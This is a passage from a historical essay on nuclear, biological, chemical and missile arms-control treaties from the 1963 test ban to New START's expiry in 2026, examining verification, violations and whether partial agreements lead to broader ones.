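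Khrushchev changed his mind about a partial ban in the summer of 1963. Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech on 10 June, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb and opposed any test ban. On 2 July he called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When Harriman and his British colleague arrived in Moscow two weeks later and raised a complete ban, Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. The three governments signed a treaty 21 days after the talks opened, according to ADST (2016), which publishes the recollections of American diplomats.

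Each country could monitor the treaty from outside the others' borders. That removed the dispute over inspectors and, in McNamara's view, any need to worry about Soviet cheating underground. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs supported it in return for promises of continued testing and better monitoring. Kennedy had earlier had doubts about staying ready to test, but until 1993 the government also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff for resuming atmospheric tests, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

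The treaty worked well against fallout. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China refused to join and together conducted more than 70 atmospheric tests afterwards. The treaty did less to limit weapons. Over the next 30 years the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about 50 a year, compared with 38 or 39 a year in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Macmillan's worry proved sound when India, a party to the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

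### The limit of 1974 and the ban of 1996

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had proposed a limit of about 20 kilotons in 1960. Seismology had improved a great deal since then, so the two governments could evidently have verified a lower limit than the one they chose. They chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere little with their weapons programmes.

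Even this treaty led to disputes over measurement. Vela research had shown that the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock around the explosion, and the rock at the main Soviet test site carried vibrations better than the rock in Nevada. Analysts used to American tests could therefore mistake a legal Soviet test for one over the limit. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations and refused to ratify the treaty without better checks. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on a protocol that allowed inspectors to take measurements on site. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had held its last test, and the United States would hold its last in 1992, so there were few tests left for the protocol to cover.

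Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recounts that the conference could act only by consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which voted to adopt it that September. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network will have 321 stations when complete. Of these, 170 are seismic, and the rest detect sound in the air and oceans or collect radioactive particles and gases. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. In 2006, the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton.

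The treaty also replaced the annual quota with inspections on request. Any party can request an inspection of a suspicious event, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve. But inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The stations already operate, so in practice the world now monitors a test ban with distant instruments alone, which Khrushchev said would be enough.

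The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they still worked. Better monitoring would not address the second concern. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

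By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the comprehensive test ban treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required had not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them as the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It also quotes Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organisation, as counting fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to start tests "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Distant instruments may not settle an accusation about extremely small explosions, but the doubt now concerns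 tests far smaller than the five kilotons that worried negotiators in 1958.

### A first step or a way to stop?

Supporters of the 1963 treaty could call it a first step, since its preamble committed the parties to keep seeking an end to all tests. *CounterPunch*, in an openly partisan history, calls it "a great betrayal of the peace movement". On this account, the treaty dissolved a powerful campaign for a full ban and let the nuclear powers replace disarmament with measures that required little of them.

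The second view is probably partly right. Fallout had frightened people who took little interest in nuclear strategy, and testing underground mostly spared them that fallout. The higher rate of testing after 1963 and the generous limit of 1974 also suggest that governments felt less pressure to stop. But CounterPunch itself says that what remained of the peace movement turned to the Vietnam War, which could have drawn campaigners away even without the treaty. It also says the movement revived around 1980, so the treaty did not end public pressure permanently.

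The charge of betrayal also assumes that a full ban was available in 1963. Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer of inspections, and the Joint Chiefs would probably have helped to defeat a full ban in the Senate. Without the partial treaty, the fallout and the campaigning would probably have continued. Nine years of campaigning had helped to produce a moratorium of almost three years but no treaty.

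It is hard to credit the partial treaty with much progress towards the 1996 ban, which came 33 years later, after the Cold War had ended. It did help in one unintended way, because more than 1,500 underground explosions gave seismologists a lot of practice. By the late 1960s, they could monitor tests about as well as negotiators had wanted to in 1963.

A better criticism of the 1963 treaty is that it put no limit on the size of underground tests. In 1960 the United States had thought that a monitoring network with posts inside the Soviet Union could identify underground tests above 20 kilotons. Without those posts, the limit might have had to be higher. But the two governments agreed to a 150-kiloton limit in 1974 without such posts, and they could have tried something similar in 1963. Difficulty with verification explains why small underground tests stayed legal in 1963, but not why the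 largest ones did.

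## What happened when states banned a whole class of weapons?

The 1963 test ban needed no inspectors because it left out the explosions hardest to identify. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons completely, again without inspectors, although these weapons are among the hardest to find. The bans on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and chemical weapons (1993) included some of the most intrusive inspection rules governments had ever accepted. Each treaty later had a serious violation or, in the case of the missile treaty, a well-supported accusation of one.

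### The biological ban of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful purpose, or weapons designed to deliver them. It allows work on vaccines and other defences, so whether an anthrax culture is legal depends on its quantity and purpose. The treaty created no inspectorate. A government that suspects another can ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

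Governments had discussed chemical and biological weapons together until 1968, when Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, partly because a chemical ban seemed to need verification that nobody had worked out. Biological weapons were no easier to check, since a country can grow a large stock from one vial in the kind of fermenter used to make vaccines. But most governments thought they would lose little by giving them up. Germs can take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight make their effects unpredictable, and an epidemic may spread back to the attacker.

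President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty. His administration considered nuclear weapons a sufficient deterrent to a biological attack. The United States therefore had nothing more to give up by signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and by the administration's reasoning a Soviet violation would not have changed the military balance. Britain's first draft would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision too.

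The Soviet Union expanded its programme almost as soon as it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines but ran laboratories and factories for the military. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months of wartime production. Defectors sometimes exaggerate, but American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 found ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

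The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists found this plausible. The United States raised the outbreak as a possible violation in 1980 but could not prove one. In October 1989, a decade after the leak, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

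The response to the largest known violation of any disarmament treaty was fairly mild. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 the three governments agreed to visit each other's sites. Foreign experts saw some of the civilian institutes, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The US government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

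### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, members of the BWC negotiated a protocol to add the verification it lacked. By spring 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the text that July, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat but might learn the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Within weeks, a report in the *New York Times* supported both points. It said that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from parts bought on the open market, to see how easily someone else could do it, and had copied a Soviet germ bomblet. The plant suggested that a small programme would be easy to hide, while the bomblet was the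 sort of defensive project that a foreign inspector could easily have mistaken for a violation. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate altogether, and the review conference broke up.

The American objection was reasonable for small programmes but weaker for one as large as Biopreparat. Under the protocol, the Soviet Union would have had to declare Stepnogorsk and explain why it needed such large fermenters, or omit from its declarations a plant that satellites could photograph. It might have lied successfully, but it would have had to lie repeatedly to visiting experts.

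Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's December 2025 session ended without the final report members had hoped to adopt, according to CBW Events' daily account, *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had settled or nearly settled 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

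That figure overstates how close the talks are to a verification system. The section on verification mostly lists what future discussions might cover. The more concrete proposals are for two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* schedules the five remaining working days for 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates already talk of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons but not their possession.

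### Chemical weapons and the Syrian declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took 21 years longer to be signed. It bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon. It now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members must declare their chemical weapons stocks, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of weapons and routinely visit civilian plants.

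The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may use managed access to protect its secrets, but it must let inspectors onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In principle, this solves the problem of undeclared sites, which negotiators had failed to solve since the 1950s. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have worried that an unsuccessful search would embarrass them and clear the suspect, or that the choice of site would reveal their intelligence sources.

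Destroying declared stocks has gone much better, and inspectors have verified all of the destruction. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had roughly 40,000 and the United States 28,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the final deadline of 2012.

That total leaves out undeclared weapons, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but gave up its chemicals to avoid American air strikes, as Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* recounts. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed and destroyed. The OPCW certified only the destruction of what Syria had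 declared, as *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025) points out, but many people on social media concluded that Syria no longer had chemical weapons.

From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. When they found a contradiction, Syria often amended its account. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts 20 amendments by October 2024. The team also recorded 26 problems, some involving large quantities of agents or munitions, and had resolved seven of them by May 2026. For a decade, inspectors could show that the declaration was unreliable but could not find what was missing.

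Outside pressure brought little further progress. Syrian government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, and American aircraft and missiles struck Syria after each attack. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Assad still did not produce an accurate declaration.

Assad's fall in December 2024 changed this. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists over 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 of them, confirmed chemical warfare agents in buried barrels, and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News (2026). Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

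The new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In June it added a production plant, two storage sites and more munitions to the declaration, and in August inspectors watched the government destroy 42 aerial bombs (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The OPCW had restored Syria's rights in July.

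Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the findings. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's UN ambassador as having "reasonable doubts" about them and accusing the OPCW of dragging out the case. The discovery of the bombs and rockets makes it hard to doubt that Assad hid weapons, but it does not by itself prove who carried out any particular attack.

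Some uncertainty will remain even with a helpful government. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Israeli air strikes have damaged sites, and the old regime hid or destroyed records.

So Syria failed to declare all its chemical weapons, but this was a less complete failure than the Soviet biological case. The treaty removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during a civil war, and inspectors warned for a decade that more was missing. Assad probably kept only a small fraction of his original stock, but he needed very little sarin to kill people in Khan Shaykhun, who had no gas masks. The American tests for adequate verification would not count this harm, because they judged whether a violation mattered by its effect on the balance between armies.

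Destroying all of a declared stock does not prove that a larger power has given up chemical weapons either. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had verified the end of Russia's declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blames Russian agents and also accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the CWC forbids. Russia denies having a chemical weapons programme. An assassination needs only a tiny laboratory stock of nerve agent, which routine factory inspections are unlikely to find.

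### Abolishing intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country's inspectors checked the other's declared numbers, at 117 Soviet and 32 American facilities, and then watched the other destroy its missiles.

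Kokeyev and Androsov describe six kinds of inspection. Inspectors checked the initial figures, watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed afterwards that none remained, and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to places on the agreed list, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors also stayed at the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and another at Magna in Utah for up to 13 years.

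The treaty also made it easier to check compliance by satellite. The banned SS-20 looked much like a permitted long-range missile, so up to six times a year either government could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a long-range missile base and display the missiles inside. The other side had six hours to comply and had to keep the missiles in view until 12 hours after the request, which gave satellites time to pass overhead.

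An earlier version of the deal would have required more inspection. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the two leaders had agreed to remove these missiles from Europe but let each country keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that a country that keeps even a few missiles also keeps the factories, repair shops, training centres and test flights that support them, and legal missiles are always moving between these places. Inspectors would have had to track them all to check that there were no extra ones. The Soviet Union would also have needed a new test range in Asia, because its existing one was in Europe. The limit of zero made all of this unnecessary.

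The negotiators simplified the task further by covering every missile in the range, nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart. The Soviet side also resisted an American proposal to convert some Pershing II missiles to a shorter range, since experts thought technicians could convert them back within 48 hours. But the treaty let each country keep the nuclear explosives from its warheads. The Americans pointed out that verifying the destruction of these explosives would have been much harder, because they are small and their design is secret.

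A smaller dispute arose in 1990, while the inspections were under way, when the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles. Moscow had supplied them before the treaty and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. The Soviet Union said the treaty did not cover the missiles because they belonged to its allies. American inspectors had not found the missiles because they could visit only places on the agreed list. New governments in Eastern Europe disclosed them, and a new government in Syria later made a similar disclosure.

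### The end of the INF Treaty

The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

According to American officials, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test alone could look legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. The United States did not publish the underlying data, though its NATO allies endorsed the accusation in December 2018.

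Russia said that the 9M729 could fly no further than 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers. The Americans stayed away, arguing that nobody can measure range by looking at a missile. Russia complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. The two governments had agreed on joint measurements during their dispute over underground nuclear tests in the 1980s, but they did not agree on any this time.

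The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, which gave the Russian complaint some support. American officials had also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of the missiles it banned. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

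The old inspections probably would not have caught the 9M729 on their own. The company that developed it is in Yekaterinburg, and the only Russian plant with permanent inspectors was at Votkinsk. The short-notice visits covered only listed sites. More years of inspection might have made cheating more awkward, and regular contact between inspectors might have made the dispute easier to manage, but the missile would still have been discovered mainly through its test flights.

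### Verification or military value?

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every state | Nearly every state | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia |
| Inspection | None | Routine and on challenge | Intensive until 2001 |
| Main violation | Soviet programme of up to 60,000 people | Syria's hidden stocks and attacks | Alleged Russian cruise missile |
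| Main evidence | Accident and defectors | Inspectors, then a new government | American intelligence |
| Treaty today | In force | In force | Ended in 2019 |

Governments banned biological weapons before chemical ones, even though a biological ban is harder to verify, which suggests that difficulty with verification was not what prevented comprehensive agreements. Military value explains the order better. Armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War and still kept large stocks of them, while few generals outside the Soviet Union thought biological weapons were much use. By the late 1980s the superpowers had less use for their ageing chemical stocks, so a ban became easier to sign. The missiles banned by the INF Treaty were also replaceable, because submarine-launched missiles and long-range land-based missiles could reach many of the same targets.

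Military value is a less satisfactory explanation of who cheated. It is circular if the only evidence that a government valued a weapon is that it cheated to keep it. The Soviet Union may have valued germ weapons more than the United States did, and Syria may have valued chemical weapons because it had no nuclear ones, but these claims need separate evidence. There is some for the Soviet Union. Leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government in the early 1970s that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons. Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme.

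That suspicion is a reason to verify a ban even when the weapon seems useless. The United States had destroyed its biological stocks by 1973, and Soviet inspectors could have confirmed at least that the known production plants had stopped work. It is hard to say whether inspections would have changed Soviet policy, because the biologists were arguing strongly for new weapons, but without inspections Moscow had little reason to stop assuming that the Americans were cheating too.

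Inspection seems to have limited the scale of cheating. The Soviet Union ran an illegal biological weapons industry for most of two decades, and during part of that time it also dismantled 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors. The same government did both, so a general willingness to cheat can't explain the difference. The low military value of hidden missiles might, and so might the difficulty of hiding them compared with germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides better evidence, because its inspectors forced a government that clearly wanted to keep its weapons to amend its account of them 20 times. However, most members of the BWC seem to have obeyed it without any inspection, presumably because they never wanted germ weapons.

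The INF Treaty had the strictest inspections of the three treaties and was the only one to collapse, whereas the BWC has lasted more than 50 years without any inspections. The number of members probably explains much of the difference. A treaty between two countries ends when either leaves, and by 2019 both Russia and the United States saw military uses for the missiles they had given up. A state that left the BWC would signal to nearly every other government that it was interested in germ warfare, and the Soviet Union found it easier to remain a member while violating the treaty.

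## Should partial agreements come first?

A government that cannot get a complete ban may sign a smaller agreement and hope it leads to a broader one. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out much of the reasoning for small agreements in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), but they made few claims about what these would lead to. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. This could include unwritten understandings and measures that left both sides with more weapons. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), Hedley Bull argued that no treaty could remove the capacity for war, because any organised society can fight. He judged an agreement by whether it made states safer, so it did not have to lead to further agreements.

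People who want partial agreements to come first also expect a small agreement to make a larger one more likely.

### Why start small?

A small agreement limits the loss if the other side cheats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other could divide a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each party would lose more by ending the series than it could gain by cheating once.

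Suppose two countries want to scrap 1,000 missiles each. If they do it all at once and one cheats, the other has given up 1,000 missiles for nothing. If they scrap 100 at a time and check after each round, it has given up only 100 more than its rival when it finds out. Suppose also that each completed round is worth 2 to each country, and that cheating brings a single gain of 5 but ends the process. A country that cheats in the first round forfeits nine later rounds, worth 18. A country that cheats in the ninth forfeits only one, worth 2, so it comes out ahead. Its rival can foresee this and may stop before the ninth round. That leaves less to lose by cheating in earlier rounds, so the plan can fail from the first round. It works only if both countries expect to keep something worth more than 5 after the last round, such as lower military spending every year. Small steps therefore offer the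 most protection early on and the least near zero, where a few hidden weapons matter most.

Later agreements can also use the inspectors, data and procedures from the first. Negotiators have to define a missile, a launcher and a deployed warhead before they can limit any of them, and the next treaty can reuse those definitions.

Keeping an agreement can also be evidence of good intentions. By Kydd's reasoning, though, keeping a minor one is weak evidence, because a government that plans to cheat later would keep it too.

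Finally, a partial agreement can build support at home. It gives politicians a success to point to and creates a group of officials who know the other side and want the work to continue. But it can also satisfy the public too early, or give opponents a chance to demand new weapons in return for their votes.

### What SALT left out

Agreements on American and Soviet strategic arms, the long-range weapons each country could use to strike the other's homeland, are the longest test of these ideas. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed in 1972, froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launchers. Satellites could count launchers, so the agreement did not need inspectors.

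The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. Engineers had just learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. In April 1970 the United States had proposed a ban on testing and deploying these multiple warheads, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, and the number of Soviet ones roughly tripled.

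Putting several warheads on each missile made the launcher limit much less useful. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired its entire force could destroy only 500 silos. With three per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The number of launchers is the same in both cases, but in the second, each side has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

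Sliwon (2015), in *Lessons Learned*, argues that SALT undermined its own stabilising effect by addressing one type of weapon at a time and omitting details. That seems right, but the lack of limits on multiple warheads did not create them. The United States had been testing them since 1968 and would probably have deployed them without SALT. The agreement did contribute indirectly to the arms build-up, because Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, made his support conditional on money for a new bomber and a new missile submarine.

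SALT also left some useful arrangements, including a permanent commission where the two governments could raise complaints in private. Because it was hard to see inside a missile, they agreed in SALT II to count every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force, but START later used a similar counting rule.

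### START and New START

| Agreement | Main limits for each side | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1972 | Missile launchers, near existing numbers | Satellites | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, then 2,250 | Satellites and counting rules | Never in force |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
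| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | No system of its own | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Satellites, data and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains that START counted each deployed missile or bomber as carrying an agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. The two sides completed their cuts by December 2001 and continued to reduce their arsenals afterward. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that both arsenals were well below the limits when the treaty expired.

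Attempts to build on START mostly failed. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, closing the gap that SALT had left. It never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Talks on START III ended without an agreement. The Moscow Treaty had no verification system of its own, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) points out that START's monitoring helped verify compliance with it while START was in force.

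New START is the best evidence that a first treaty makes the next one easier. The START talks took nine years, with a long break, while the New START talks took about one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the two presidents agreed at the outset to take START's definitions, data exchanges and inspections and make them simpler and cheaper. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) judged that the negotiators had streamlined the old system without losing essential information. Critics disagreed, because American monitors left the Votkinsk missile factory when START expired and did not return.

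The new treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile. Twice a year each side declared its totals. Inspectors could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. Each missile and bomber also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against the declared list.

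The United States and Russia each made all 18 inspections they were permitted in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that by early 2020 they had together carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calculates that New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is 74 per cent below START's limit of 6,000. This overstates the cut because the treaties counted warheads differently. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although some bombers can carry more than a dozen.

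There is less evidence that partial agreements build domestic support over time. The Senate approved START by 93 votes to 6 in 1992 but New START by only 71 to 26 in 2010, after the Obama administration had promised more than $85 billion over ten years for American warhead laboratories and factories. Partisanship in Washington had grown in the meantime, so the treaties may not have caused the decline, but they evidently did not prevent it.

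### How the inspections ended

The two governments stopped inspections in early 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States was ready to resume in June 2022, but that August Russia refused an American inspection and then barred all inspections, claiming that its own inspectors faced obstacles. In November it called off a meeting in Cairo meant to settle the matter, according to the Arms Control Association (2023). President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

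Putin argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. This was a plausible case of the transparency-security trade-off. But Russia also stopped the routine data exchanges and the meetings of the treaty's commission, which exposed far less than a visit to a base. That suggests Russia also wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

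Russia promised to stay within the limits, and the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how well the United States could check this without inspectors. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but could not rule out a small excess for part of the year. Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022 and 1,549 that September, one below the limit. A few missiles moving in or out of maintenance could put it over the limit. Such movements are hard to detect by satellite, and the notifications had helped the United States track them. The department did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security.

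New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

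Opponents of the offer had reasonable objections. Schneider points out in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) that the offer included no verification. Weaver argues in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2025) that limits set with only Russia in mind no longer suit the United States, which now faces two nuclear rivals. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, complained that New START had left out tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more. On the other side, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if the limits lapsed.

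The American government thus turned down a small, unverified agreement partly because it wanted a broader one, and so far it has neither. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no timetable and did not mention a treaty (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with or without China (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). Yuri Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, later said nobody had yet planned three-way consultations (Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026)).

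China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, because its arsenal is much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement at Shenzhen left this demand out, which might be a small opening for negotiation. But Trump said the same day that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to give up 2,000.

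The leaders also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the INF Treaty and START, though it is hard to know how much it helped. The five recognised nuclear powers endorsed the same words in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

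### Do partial agreements get in the way?

A partial agreement can push competition into whatever it leaves uncovered. Multiple warheads are the usual example, but the 1922 naval treaty is an earlier one. After it capped battleships, the great powers competed in building cruisers just under the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for each ship. Such competition can also create demand for a second agreement. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too, though the treaty system collapsed a few years later, when Japan left it.

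Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, made a more sweeping criticism. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) she accused the superpowers of managing the arms race together. In her account, each made proposals it expected the other to refuse, and the two then agreed on measures that barely constrained them, such as a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, where neither had much wish to put them. She thought SALT's ceilings were high enough to allow what both sides already planned to build.

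Myrdal supported some partial agreements. She pressed hard for a complete test ban, which is partial in that it leaves existing weapons alone. She objected to agreements that stop nothing a government wants to do. Her objection is a good test for claims of progress, but it undervalues early bans. The seabed ban was easy to agree on because no navy had yet built a force there. If the superpowers had waited until the ban restricted something they wanted to do, they might never have agreed to it.

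Another worry is that a limit makes the weapons it allows respectable. A government with 1,500 warheads can say it is keeping its promises, and an official who proposes 500 has to explain why the agreed number isn't good enough. Bull, who had helped make the case for arms control in 1961, came to share part of this concern. In a 1976 article, "Arms Control and World Order", he argued that Soviet-American agreements also served to preserve the two countries' special position over other countries.

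### The promise in Article VI

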